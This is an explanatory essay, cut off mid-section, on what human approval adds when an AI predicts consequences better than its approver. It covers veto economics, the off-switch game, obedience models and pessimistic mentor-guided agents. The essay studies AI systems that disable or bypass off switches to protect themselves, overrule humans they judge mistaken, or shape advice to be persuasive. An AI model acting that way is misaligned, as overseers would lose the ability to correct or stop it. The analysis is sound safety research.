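# What human sign-off adds when the AI foresees consequences better than the approver

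## What an approval step can contribute

Human approval, or sign-off, means that a person must agree before an AI system may carry out an action. It is one form of human oversight, and engineers and legislators use it when a mistake would be expensive or permanent. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is that AI agents, systems that carry out long chains of steps on their own, can take wrong actions that nobody can reverse, and testers cannot list all of those actions before release. Because people cannot approve every step either, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky and how reversible the action is. The value of sign-off is less clear when the AI predicts the consequences of its action better than the approver does.

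Suppose an AI runs a national power grid. A line overloads and trips, its load moves to the neighbouring lines, and they start to trip too. The AI asks the engineer on duty for permission to cut off the northern region in a way that destroys the connecting equipment, so that in practice the region will never rejoin the grid. The AI predicts that the rest of the country will keep its power.

The AI is the proposer and the engineer is the approver. The cut-off is a flagged action, meaning someone marked it beforehand as possibly catastrophic and irreversible, so the AI has to wait for the engineer's answer. She holds a veto, so she can stop the proposal but cannot choose a different action. The default is what happens if she refuses or doesn't answer, which tonight means the cascade continues.

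*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) distinguishes a human who must take part in each decision from an overseer who watches a running system and can step in. The engineer has the first role, but that doesn't guarantee meaningful oversight, since a person who only rubber-stamps the machine's output provides none.

### Five functions

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue in *Humans in the Loop* that lawmakers who require a human in the loop rarely explain what the human is for, and they list nine possible roles. Some, such as preserving jobs, have little to do with a flagged action. Five functions are relevant: new information, value input, procedural legitimacy, accountability, and a veto that catches errors. These functions require quite different knowledge from the approver.

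An approver can contribute new information when she knows something relevant that the AI does not. For example, the engineer may have just heard by phone that the backup generator at the north's main hospital is in pieces. She has to understand the proposal well enough to see that this fact matters, but she doesn't have to understand how cascades spread. She also needs a way to pass the fact on, because a refusal alone conveys almost none of what she knows.

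Value input is a judgement about which outcome is better. Crootof and her co-authors describe a medical system that calculates a treatment's risk by assuming the patient can have a blood transfusion. That assumption fails if the clinic has no blood or if the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions on principle. A doctor who points out the empty blood bank adds information, while a doctor who reports the patient's refusal tells the system what this patient is willing to accept. On the grid, the AI may correctly forecast that either forty thousand people will lose their supply permanently or six million will have no power for nine days, but somebody still has to decide which is worse. The engineer can contribute to that decision if she knows the priorities of the people she acts for and has an honest description of both outcomes.

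Procedural legitimacy comes from the right person deciding in the right way. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, the philosopher Estlund calls inferring authority from expertise the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), he applies the question to the idea that economists should get more votes because they know best. It applies equally well to an AI with an excellent model of the grid. To make a decision legitimate in this sense, the approver needs mostly institutional knowledge: whether the decision is hers to make, whether she has followed the procedure, and whether she has standing, the right to accept a risk on behalf of the people who would bear it. A night-shift engineer may well lack standing to cut a region off from the grid permanently, even if she is an excellent engineer.

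If legitimacy also requires giving the northerners reasons, the approver has to do more. Crootof and her co-authors hold that she needs insight into the machine's decision to genuinely justify it, but doesn't need the power to change it. Without that insight, she is inventing a rationale afterwards. They also cite a 2021 study in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved. This suggests that human involvement can make a decision seem more legitimate whether or not the approver's explanation is accurate.

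Accountability means that somebody answers for the result. *Humans in the Loop* argues that the person in the loop can fairly be held responsible if she has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. Without these she can still be blamed, because blame requires only her name on a form. This makes accountability the easiest of the five functions to fake. Someone who absorbs the legal and moral consequences is called a "liability sponge", or a "moral crumple zone" if this protects the technology and the people who built or bought it. In 2017 the destroyer USS John McCain collided with another ship and ten sailors died. The captain had put an error-prone navigation system into manual mode without knowing that this removed safeguards, and the display showing which station was steering used such small type that neither helmsman noticed the wrong one had control. The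 Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same system on its destroyers.

Most people who ask for sign-off have in mind a veto that catches errors. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, treat the overseer's monitoring as signal detection, in which cues to a problem must reach her and she must notice them and read them correctly. She must then be able to act. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds, from earlier work, that she needs self-control and fitting intentions, which in practice means staying attentive and wanting to do the job. She can meet all these conditions without predicting consequences better than the AI. For example, she could spot a stale sensor reading or the wrong region in the request without simulating anything.

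Michigan's unemployment agency gives some idea of how much an approval step can help. Its software accused people of welfare fraud and began garnishing their wages with no human involved, and a later audit found 93 percent of its determinations wrong. Where a human reviewed the accusations, 44 percent were wrong, which is still a terrible error rate. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, so the whole gap can't be attributed to human review.

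### Ignorance of consequences and ignorance of values

"The AI knows better" can mean that it is better at predicting what will happen or at judging what is worth wanting. An approver who predicts consequences much less well than the AI can still be the authority on values.

Weather forecasting is a clear example of this division. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, considers a user who can pay a cost C to protect against bad weather or risk a loss L. The user should protect whenever the probability of the event exceeds C/L. The forecaster supplies the probability without knowing the ratio, which depends on the user's circumstances. Studies he cites put the ratio at 0.125 for gritting winter roads and between 0.02 and 0.05 for orchards, so with a 10 percent chance of trouble the orchardist should act and the road authority should not. Both can rely on the same forecaster without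 understanding the atmosphere.

*Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) gives a similar example from medicine, in which a man would choose a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20 percent or more and decline it otherwise. His threshold shows that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A statistical model can estimate his risk far better than he can, but its estimate can't show that he should have used a threshold of 10 percent.

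The approver's values are harder to separate from knowledge of the consequences in the grid case. A biopsy patient has a fair idea of what a biopsy is, but the engineer may never have thought about what a region becomes after five years without electricity. She can only apply her values to outcomes she understands, and tonight her understanding comes from the AI's description. If that description leaves out something she would have cared about, her approval expresses a preference about a situation that will not occur. So an approver who can't foresee the consequences can still contribute her values, provided somebody reports the consequences honestly and in terms she can weigh.

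### What a veto is worth

Error-catching is the function whose value we can calculate. Let p be the chance that a flagged proposal is catastrophic, L the loss if a catastrophic proposal goes ahead, and B the gain if a sound one does. Both L and B are relative to the default, which counts as zero. The approver refuses a share s of the catastrophic proposals (her catch rate) and a share f of the sound ones (her false refusal rate). Each request for her approval reduces the net gain by c.

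With no approval step, every proposal goes ahead and the average result is (1 − p)·B − p·L. With the step, a catastrophe gets through only when she misses it, and a gain arrives only when she lets it through, so the average becomes (1 − p)(1 − f)·B − p(1 − s)·L − c. Subtracting the first from the second gives the value of the veto compared with always acting:

p·s·L − (1 − p)·f·B − c

The expression for an approval step's value has three terms: the catastrophes the approver prevents, the good actions she blocks, and the burden of asking her. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) derives an equivalent expression for storm warnings, in which a warning takes the place of a refusal.

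Now let one proposal in a hundred be catastrophic, with L = 1000, B = 1 and free asking.

| Approver | Catch rate s | False refusal rate f | Value over always acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses one in ten at random | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Fairly good judge | 0.90 | 0.10 | 8.90 |
| Refuses everything | 1 | 1 | 9.01 |
| Better judge | 0.95 | 0.10 | 9.40 |
| Perfect judge | 1 | 0 | 10.00 |

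The random approver doesn't understand the proposals, yet her approval step is still worth 0.90 per proposal, because any refusal is useful when the average proposal loses money. But a rule of never acting is worth ten times as much and needs no engineer. Even the fairly good judge, who catches nine catastrophes in ten, does slightly worse than that rule.

An uninformed approver refuses sound and catastrophic proposals at the same rate, so s and f both equal some r, and the value of her veto is r·(p·L − (1 − p)·B) − c. The expression in brackets does not depend on her. If it is positive, the best r is 1, which means refusing everything; if it is negative, the best r is 0, which means refusing nothing. So whatever the numbers, an uninformed veto never beats the better of two fixed rules, always act and never act, and it does worse whenever c is above zero. Giving ruin more weight raises L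 but does not change this conclusion. At most, a random veto is a hedge for a designer who cannot tell which fixed rule is better.

To beat both fixed rules, the approver's refusals have to match the catastrophic proposals closely enough. When asking is free, Stephenson's two conditions are that s/f must be greater than (1 − p)·B/(p·L), and (1 − s)/(1 − f) must be less than the same quantity. That quantity is 0.099 in the example, so an approver who wrongly refuses one sound proposal in ten has to catch more than 91 percent of the catastrophic ones. Whether sign-off helps depends as much on the mix of proposals as on the approver. If catastrophes are rarer, the first condition becomes the harder one to meet. At one in ten thousand, always acting becomes the better fixed rule, and the better judge from the table now has a value of about −0.005, because she blocks so many sound proposals for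 each disaster she stops.

A high catch rate alone is no evidence that an approver is any good, because an approver who refuses everything catches every unsafe action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), a study of approval screens for AI agents, argues that a screen has not succeeded if it reduces unsafe approvals by prompting blanket rejection. If blanket rejection is the best policy, the organisation should ban the action and let the engineer do something else. Measured catch rates for people who approve AI actions are often low.

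Averages are also an odd way to judge something that can happen only once. In Stephenson's simulated example, a false alarm rate of 0.08 gave the lowest average loss, but a rate of 0.23 kept extreme losses smallest. Someone who mainly fears the worst outcome therefore has reason to accept more false refusals than the formula recommends, provided the refusals still carry some information.

An approval step can reduce errors and still not be worth its cost. In a model of checking scanned financial documents, *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) shows that review beats immediate acceptance only if the chance that an item is correct is below 1 − r − c/L, where r is the probability of an error remaining after review, c is the cost of review and L is the loss from accepting an error. If 99 percent of items are correct, c = 1 and L = 1000, then r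 must be below 0.9 percent. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) reaches a related result for automated classifiers. Human review is worthwhile only in a middle range of risk, with automatic rejection on one side and automatic acceptance on the other, and if review costs too much, that range disappears. On the grid, c includes the harm from every line that trips while the engineer is reading.

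An approver who cannot follow the AI's predictions may still be informed in this sense. She may know a fact that the AI doesn't. Or the AI may have predicted the outcome perfectly but misjudged whether anybody wants it, in which case her values alone can push s above f. The formula also leaves out legitimacy and accountability, and a society could reasonably keep human approval for their sake even where the veto is worth nothing by the formula.

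### Questions to put to a real case

Whether an actual approval step contributed any of this depends on what the approver knew that the proposer did not, which people often leave out when they describe the case. If the engineer had only the AI's own summary, it is hard to see how her refusals could have reflected anything the AI had missed.

In the table, refusing a proposal led to a harmless default. If refusal instead causes a nationwide blackout, B might also be 1000, and refusing everything is then worth −980 per proposal.

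Who bore the risk, and did they have any say in choosing the approver? If an engineer approves a power cut in the north, the people there lose their electricity whether or not the engineer has ever been there. Who answered for the result afterwards, and could that person have changed it? How much money, attention and time did it take to get a decision?

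## The off-switch game: when an AI gains by asking first

On the grid, the AI waits for the engineer's approval because someone built it to. Would it still ask if it could act without permission and its only goal were to do what is best for her?

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a very small model in which we can work out whether an AI gains by asking first. The AI is considering one action. It can carry out the action straight away, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it proceed or switches it off. The action is worth an amount U to the human, and switching off is worth zero. The human knows U, while the AI has only a probability distribution over it. Both receive the same payoff, so the model excludes AIs whose aims differ from the human's.

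Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off yields 0. If the AI asks a human who knows which case holds, she allows the action in the good case and blocks it in the bad one, so asking yields 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The AI gains by asking even though nobody forces it to ask and it has no particular respect for her authority.

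Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this in general for a rational human, one who permits the action exactly when U is zero or more. Asking is then never worse than the other two moves, and it is strictly better whenever the AI thinks U could be either positive or negative. Even an AI that is 99 percent sure of its action should ask, because it loses nothing if she says yes, and she says no only when stopping the action helps. This is an instance of the rule in decision theory that free information never hurts.

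The AI gains from asking only if her answer depends on U. If she presses the switch at random, her veto is uninformed, and the AI does at least as well by choosing for itself.

Real approvers fall somewhere in between. Suppose the human gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Asking now yields 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 20, or 6 − 14e, and this beats stopping only while e is below 3/7, about 43 percent. That is a generous allowance, and it exists because the AI's own guess is so poor. It shrinks quickly as the AI grows more confident:

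| AI's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of asking | Asking is best while e is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 − 14e | 43% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 − 11e | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 2% |
| 0.999 | 9.97 | 9.99 − 10.01e | 0.2% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows well what it should do and the toddler is a terrible judge of driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

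They also derive a formula for a human who makes noisy choices. She permits the action with probability π(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a more erratic human, and the AI's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of asking over the AI's next best move is then

σ²·E[π′(U)] − |μ|·Pr(C)

Here π′(U) is how steeply her probability of permitting the action rises as the action gets better, and C is the event that she overrules the AI's best guess. The first term is the AI's uncertainty multiplied by how strongly her decisions respond to the action's true value. The second is what the AI would lose on average if her overrulings were unrelated to that value.

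This noise model assumes that the human rarely errs when much is at stake. That seems fair for a choice of coffee but is a poor fit for flagged actions, because an approver who can't foresee a catastrophe may err exactly when U is most negative. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the assumption and works out the AI's choice for any belief and any pattern of human error, finding that it depends on only five statistics.

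In the original paper's simulations, the AI produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. More uncertainty than that gave it a stronger incentive to ask but made it less useful, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from. A designer therefore can't fix the problem by making the AI as unsure as possible.

### When each side knows something

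The human in this game knows far more than the engineer does, because they know U, the value of the action including all its consequences.

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. Each player observes something about the state of the world, and neither has to know all of it. Their main example is the File Deletion Game. A person wants the AI to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The AI has obtained code that works on just one of them, either legacy code for 1.0 or modern code for 2.0, and only the AI knows which kind it has. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code pays:

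| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes the old system, while legacy code on the new one fails harmlessly. Not running the code pays zero.

If the AI always asks, she learns nothing about the code from a request. On version 1.0, saying yes is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she agrees. The average over the four cases is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

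Suppose the AI instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The legacy payoffs are 3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0. For modern code, she refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, so the payoffs are 0 and 5. The average is 7/4, and Garber and colleagues show that no other pair of policies does as well. She answers as she did before, so the whole gain comes from legacy code on version 1.0, which works but which she would have refused for fear of a crash. Without her, the AI could average only 1/2, so her approval still adds a lot, provided the AI asks only about modern code.

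One party's observations are redundant if they add nothing about the state of the world to what the other party already sees. Formally, the human's observations are redundant if they are independent of the state given the AI's observations. The general result, Proposition 4.3, is that when the human's observations are redundant, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the AI never asks, and when the AI's observations are redundant, there is one in which it always asks.

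The proposition is that such a pair exists, and others may do equally well. In this model, asking does not itself reduce the payoff, so an AI could ask a human who always agrees and lose nothing. If asking reduced the payoff even slightly, the AI would do better not to ask that human.

The state includes what the approver wants, so better forecasts alone don't make her observations redundant. They are redundant if the AI already knows everything she knows that affects the payoff, even if there are other things it doesn't know. Whether people in a given job know something relevant that the AI doesn't is an empirical question, and researchers have tested it on emergency-room doctors.

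If she can tell the AI everything she observes, it again has no need to ask. In the File Deletion Game, she could type in the version number. The AI would then run the code only when it works, for an average payoff of 2, which is better than any arrangement of approvals achieves. So if an approver has only new information to offer, letting her give it to the AI may be more useful than giving her a veto.

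### Why a better-informed human may be asked less

It seems natural that an AI would consult a human more often once she knew more. Garber and colleagues show that this can fail, using a variant with three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

At first she sees only the first digit of the version number, so she can't tell 1.0 from 1.1. If the AI asks before running either type of code, she refuses on 1.0 and 1.1, because the four payoffs for those versions add up to −3, and she agrees on 2.0. The average payoff over the six cases is 6/6 = 1. Running type A without asking would add a +1 and a −2 that she now blocks, lowering the total by 1, so the AI keeps asking.

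Then she learns to read the full number. If the AI still asked about both types, she would refuse on 1.0, where the payoffs add up to −4, and agree on 1.1, where they add up to +1. Both answers would be wrong for type A, because she would block the +1 and approve the −2. The AI therefore does better by running type A without asking and consulting her only about type B, where her answers are always right. The average payoff rises to 8/6 = 4/3, and the AI consults her on half as many proposals.

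Giving either player more information never lowers the best average result they can reach, but it can make the AI ask more often or less often. The same paper has examples in which taking information away from the AI makes it ask less, and one in which a single extra message from the AI to the human changes the AI from always asking to almost never asking. How often the AI asks is therefore a poor measure of how much good the human is doing.

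All of this assumes that the game has one round, that answering takes the human no time or effort, that she is rational, and that both players share the same payoff. Garber and colleagues add that the payoff in a model may not capture everything the human wants, in which case the game's optimal policy may be bad for her.

### When the AI thinks the human is mistaken

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a human who gives an order in every round and an AI that infers what she wants from her orders. The paper measures the AI's obedience, which is the probability that it does as she says, and its autonomy advantage, which is the extra reward it earns compared with an AI that follows every order.

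If the human always orders the best action, an AI can do no better than obey. If she sometimes errs, an AI that has learned her preferences can do better than her orders, but only by disobeying some of them. In the long run, it follows an order only when the ordered action is the best one available. The worse her judgement, the more the AI eventually gains by overruling her, though bad orders also make her preferences slower to learn.

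The advantage an AI gains from using its own judgment can reverse when its model leaves out something people care about. Milli and colleagues simulated an AI choosing among ten actions, where the human's preferences depended on ten features of each action. They gave the AI a model with either too many features or too few. With irrelevant extra features, the AI obeyed more than it should have but eventually gained the full advantage over an AI that followed every order. With features missing, it obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than the fully obedient AI.

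The AI managing the grid might have a model that counts customers and hours without power but ignores whether a cut-off is permanent. The engineer keeps refusing permanent cut-offs. No weighting of customers against hours explains her refusals, so the AI attributes them to error. It rates her as less reliable after each one and learns to discount them, even though she is right every time.

An AI can't settle this just by watching her longer. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes, nobody can infer both what a person wants and how rational she is from behaviour alone. A designer has to assume something about one to learn about the other, and the assumption may be wrong.

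Milli and colleagues offer a partial test for whether an AI's model is missing something. Their AI adopts whichever preferences would make the orders it has seen most likely. With an adequate model, it should agree with nearly any first order, since some set of preferences will make that order sensible. So the AI obeys for the first ten rounds and checks how often it would have followed each order if it had seen only that one. If the rate is well below 100 percent, the model is probably missing something, and the AI obeys from then on. In simulations, this AI earned more than the same learner without the test when features were missing, and did just as well when they weren't. Milli and colleagues want AI systems to decide intelligently when to follow orders in the long term, and to err on the side of obedience until then.

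### An AI that has finished learning

In the table of error rates, the case for asking weakened as the AI became more confident. Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have turned this into a general objection, which they call the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with an AI that believes humans want one of three things: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. The AI starts making blue paperclips and a programmer reaches for the off switch, which is good evidence that humans don't want those. If the AI had to choose immediately between red paperclips and yellow staples, it might do best to let her switch it off, because humans would then go on to pursue what they want.

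But it can also keep running, find out which of the two is right, and then produce that. By its own estimate, this is better than being switched off. Its uncertainty gives it a reason to study the human but no lasting reason to let her decide. If it foresees that it will eventually learn all it can, it already has a reason to protect itself. None of the three theories is right, and this AI can't arrive at a fourth however much it studies her.

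Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noticed part of this. In their game, the AI can learn about U only from the human's answer. They warn that an AI with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide.

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch game paper, replied to the objection in an exchange published by Astral Codex Ten. He argued that an AI with sensible starting beliefs should never become certain of something false, and that it will act cautiously and ask permission while it can still learn more. Continuing to run and observe is also an action, which might use scarce resources or block a railway line, so the AI has reason to ask about that too unless it is guaranteed to be harmless. And if the AI misunderstood human values only slightly, so that people got 99.9 percent of what they could have had, they would probably still be better off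 than they could be without its help.

Yudkowsky answered that the AI stops investigating when further evidence is no longer worth the effort of gathering it, which can happen well before the AI is certain. He expects any learning rule that people now know how to write down to converge on something far from what humans value.

According to Astral Codex Ten, the main question is whether the AI could end up with a wrong model that cannot be corrected. If its starting beliefs leave room for the truth and it learns properly, the AI will usually be right when it overrules the human, and she will do worse by insisting. The objection then comes down to doubt about the starting beliefs. That seems correct but not very reassuring, because the risk of a model going wrong is one of the main reasons people want an off switch.

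The AI in the earlier example, which gives its action a 99.9 percent chance of being good, will accept an approver only if she errs less than 0.2 percent of the time. Suppose its designer thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the AI's model is wrong and that the real odds are still 60 to 40. For the designer, the chance of a bad action is then 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.4, or about 2.1 percent, and asking is worthwhile if the approver errs less than about 4 percent of the time. So the designer should require approval even from people who err up to about twenty times as often as the AI would accept, as long as they judge equally well when the model has failed. The AI could include the 5 percent in its own calculation, but that figure would then be part of its model and might also be wrong.

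Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that a small programming error can make an AI disregard what a human tells it. The off-switch game is based on CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI tries to maximise a human's reward while learning from her behaviour what that reward is. In Carey's example, the AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the human knows which. There is a 10 percent chance that a programmer has typed a plus for a minus, which makes the AI value the risky action at 2 or 54 and prefer it whatever she says. One time in twenty, the result is a loss of 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. The other cases can add at most 1.9, so the average is negative.

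Adding an off button helps only if the AI is hard-coded to obey it, because a faulty AI otherwise has no reason to. If the AI must shut down on command whatever it believes, the human can order the safe action and then order a shutdown if the AI takes the risky path anyway. A working AI earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9. The human's veto improves the outcome even though she gives the faulty AI no information it can use.

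This fix works only while the AI can't avoid the button. When Carey lets the faulty AI bypass it, the expected loss returns. If the designer offers a large reward for shutting down, even a working AI has an incentive to be switched off, and it achieves nothing. If the reward only compensates the AI for what it would have earned, small differences decide the outcome. The AI accepts the button if avoiding it takes slightly more effort than leaving it alone, and avoids it if it can gain slightly by using the button's hardware for something else.

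Carey also describes a case that Milli's test would miss. Suppose the AI's model gives a good action and a bad action the same label. The AI watches the human repeatedly choose the good one and concludes that it predicts her perfectly. After the trial period, it carries out the bad one every time. He would rather have a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even if much of the rest of the system is wrong.

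### Extensions since 2025

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, keep the original idea but make the AI learn from actual choices, such as a cook's preferences between risottos with different amounts of butter. They confirm that the AI leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about the human's utility. In their example, the AI can learn how the cook ranks the recipes but not how much better one is than another. Similarly, an AI that knew only how the engineer ranks outcomes would not know what risk of a permanent cut-off she would accept to avoid a nationwide blackout.

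Other papers no longer rely on the AI's uncertainty alone. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result needs an AI that is already trying to serve a human's utility, and that building one is an unsolved problem. It offers a way to alter any goal so that the AI accepts shutdown. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) starts from the partially observable game and penalises any opening move that permanently removes later options. The northern cut-off would incur that penalty however good the AI's forecast was.

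*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) comes closest to modelling an approver who understands less than the AI. At each step, the AI chooses whether to act or ask, and the human chooses whether to trust it or check. Overman and Bayati prove that, under certain conditions, if the AI gains by acting more independently, the human will not be worse off. One condition is that asking carries some penalty for the AI. Another is that a shared function links the two players' incentives. The paper treats both as requirements for the designer to meet.

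In their first test, an AI crossed a grid in which patches of lava had appeared since its training. The human didn't know where it was going, but she could still help because she could recognise lava. When she stepped in, she picked at random among the moves that avoided it. The AI learned to ask near lava, she learned to look there, and the AI reached its goal without touching any.

The second test used everyday software tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock, where vague instructions could let in the wrong people. Safety violations also fell in this test, but a language model played the human, so the result is weak evidence of what a real person would notice. In both tests, as in the proof, the overseer could step in only if the AI chose to ask.

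## A cautious AI that hands choices to a mentor

In the off-switch game, the AI picks an action and the human can only allow it or stop it. An AI could instead hand over the choice itself. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, design an AI that does this. The human who takes over is a mentor, and she doesn't judge the AI's plan or even see it. She picks an action of her own and the AI carries it out. (A computer policy that people already trust can also fill the role.)

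Nobody can list every bad outcome in a complicated environment, so engineers can't program an AI to avoid them all by name. Cohen and Hutter therefore want an AI that avoids catastrophes nobody has described to it.

### Planning for the worst case

The AI is a reinforcement learner, which means it receives a numerical reward after each action (here between 0 and 1) and tries to collect as much as it can over time. It doesn't know how its environment works, so it keeps a large collection of world-models. Each one is a complete hypothesis about what the AI will observe and what reward it will get, given everything that has happened so far and its next action. The AI starts with a probability for each world-model and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, so models that predict well gain probability.

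The designer picks a number β between 0 and 1. At every step the AI ranks its world-models by probability and takes them from the top until their combined probability exceeds β. For each plan, it finds the lowest expected reward that any model in this set predicts, then follows the plan for which that reward is highest.

Suppose the AI on the power grid has three world-models and two plans, with these expected rewards:

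| World-model | Probability | Permanent cut-off | Rolling power cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cut-off stops the cascade cleanly | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| The cut-off stops it after some damage | 0.08 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| The cut-off ruins the whole grid | 0.02 | 0 | 0.5 |

An AI that maximised its average reward would choose the cut-off, which averages 0.874, over rolling cuts, which average 0.598. With β = 0.95, the set contains only the first two models. The cut-off's worst value is then 0.8, so the cautious AI also chooses it. With β = 0.99, the set also includes the third model, which lowers the cut-off's worst value to 0, so the AI chooses rolling cuts. It thinks ruin is no more likely than before, but it now has to take the possibility into account.

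An AI this cautious rarely tries anything new, so it could miss good plans that its mentor knows. It therefore keeps a set of hypotheses about how the mentor chooses. At each step it draws one hypothesis and one world-model at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates the reward the mentor would earn if both were true. If that reward exceeds the AI's own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, the mentor chooses. In the example with β = 0.99, the AI's worst-case value is 0.5. If the mentor would earn 0.9 under the drawn hypothesis and world-model, and the margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the AI has a 20 percent chance of handing over the choice. The mentor also chooses whenever every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

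### What the AI will and won't do

Cohen and Hutter assume that the AI's world-models include the true environment, that its hypotheses about the mentor include how she really chooses, and that the rewards it receives never fall below some positive minimum. They then prove that, with probability 1, the AI's expected future reward in the true environment, V(AI), at least matches the mentor's, V(mentor), in the limit (lim inf [V(AI) − V(mentor)] ≥ 0). They also prove that θₜ, the probability that the AI hands over the choice at step t, goes to zero.

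The AI can end up doing better than its mentor. In one example, choosing heads gives a reward of 1 and choosing tails gives 1/2, and the mentor chooses between them by flipping a fair coin. The AI learns to choose heads more than half the time, however high β is.

The safety result concerns any event E that has never happened before and that a computer could check for quickly enough from the AI's history and its next action. With probability at least

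1 − (1 − β)/(c_E·w(μ))

the AI never causes E for the first time in its whole life. Either the mentor picks the action that causes E, or E never happens. The designers don't have to know what E is.

Here μ is the true environment and w(μ) is the probability the AI gives it at the start. For every event E, the AI also has a twin of the true model that makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. The twin's starting probability is c_E·w(μ). While the twin is in the set, any action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero, so the AI does something else or, if every plan has a worst-case value of zero, lets the mentor choose.

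Suppose β = 0.99999 and a twin starts with a probability of 0.001. The twin is certain to be in the set while its probability is above 1 − β, or 0.00001, because the other models can't add up to β without it. That stops being certain only if the twin's probability falls to a hundredth of its starting value. Until E happens, the evidence can't favour the truth over its twin, so the twin's probability can fall that far only if the truth's does too. For a Bayesian learner, the chance of the truth's probability ever falling that far is at most 1 in 100. So the AI respects the precedent with a probability of at least 99 percent, as the formula gives: 1 − 0.00001/0.001 = 0.99. There is also at least a 99 percent chance that it does so for every event whose twin starts at 0.001 or higher, because the argument fails for any of them only if the truth's probability falls to a hundredth of its starting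 value.

The guarantee is sensitive to β. With β = 0.999 and the same twin, the formula gives zero, so it guarantees nothing. If the twin's starting probability is one in a million, β has to be 0.99999999 to restore the 99 percent guarantee. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first, so that the AI begins with a higher probability for the true environment.

This caution doesn't wear off the way Yudkowsky feared it would for an AI that has finished learning what humans want. The pessimistic AI also eventually stops asking the mentor, but it keeps avoiding E without supervision because nothing it observes before E can rule out the gloomy twin.

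### Choosing an action and approving one

Many other systems rely on a human to watch an AI and step in. Cohen and Hutter warn that this person may not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if the disaster is so complicated that she would never cause it by accident herself.

Suppose the grid AI proposes forty switching operations that each look harmless but together destroy a transformer that takes two years to replace. As an approver, the engineer has to find the danger in a plan she didn't make, and she can't. As a mentor, she would follow her handbook and cut power to one district after another. Her inability to spot the danger makes her a poor approver, but she can still be a good mentor because she would never think of the forty operations herself.

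In the earlier table of approvers, where a catastrophe loses 1000 and a sound action gains 1, the fairly good judge averages −0.11 per proposal. A mentor whose own actions gained only 0.3 but caused a catastrophe just once in 10,000 choices would average about 0.2, which is better than the judge despite the 70 percent smaller gain. If she caused a catastrophe once in 1,000 choices, she would average −0.7, and the approver would be the better option.

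An approver's one large advantage is that she can say yes to a good plan she could never have devised. If a sound proposal gained 100 instead of 1, the same approver would average about 88, while a mentor who kept to her handbook would still average 0.2.

If the AI advises the mentor before she chooses, and she follows the advice because it came from the AI, she is an approver again. We trusted her not to destroy the transformer because she would never have come up with the forty operations, but now the AI has shown them to her. The problem is worse if training on human approval has taught the AI to make its advice persuasive.

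### When the mentor is wrong or nobody dares

The safety guarantee covers only the actions that the AI chooses, so the mentor can cause a catastrophe without violating it. Her mistakes can also allow the AI to do damage later, because the guarantee covers only events that have never happened before. If she permanently cuts off one region, a permanent cut-off is no longer unprecedented, and the guarantee no longer prevents the AI from cutting off another.

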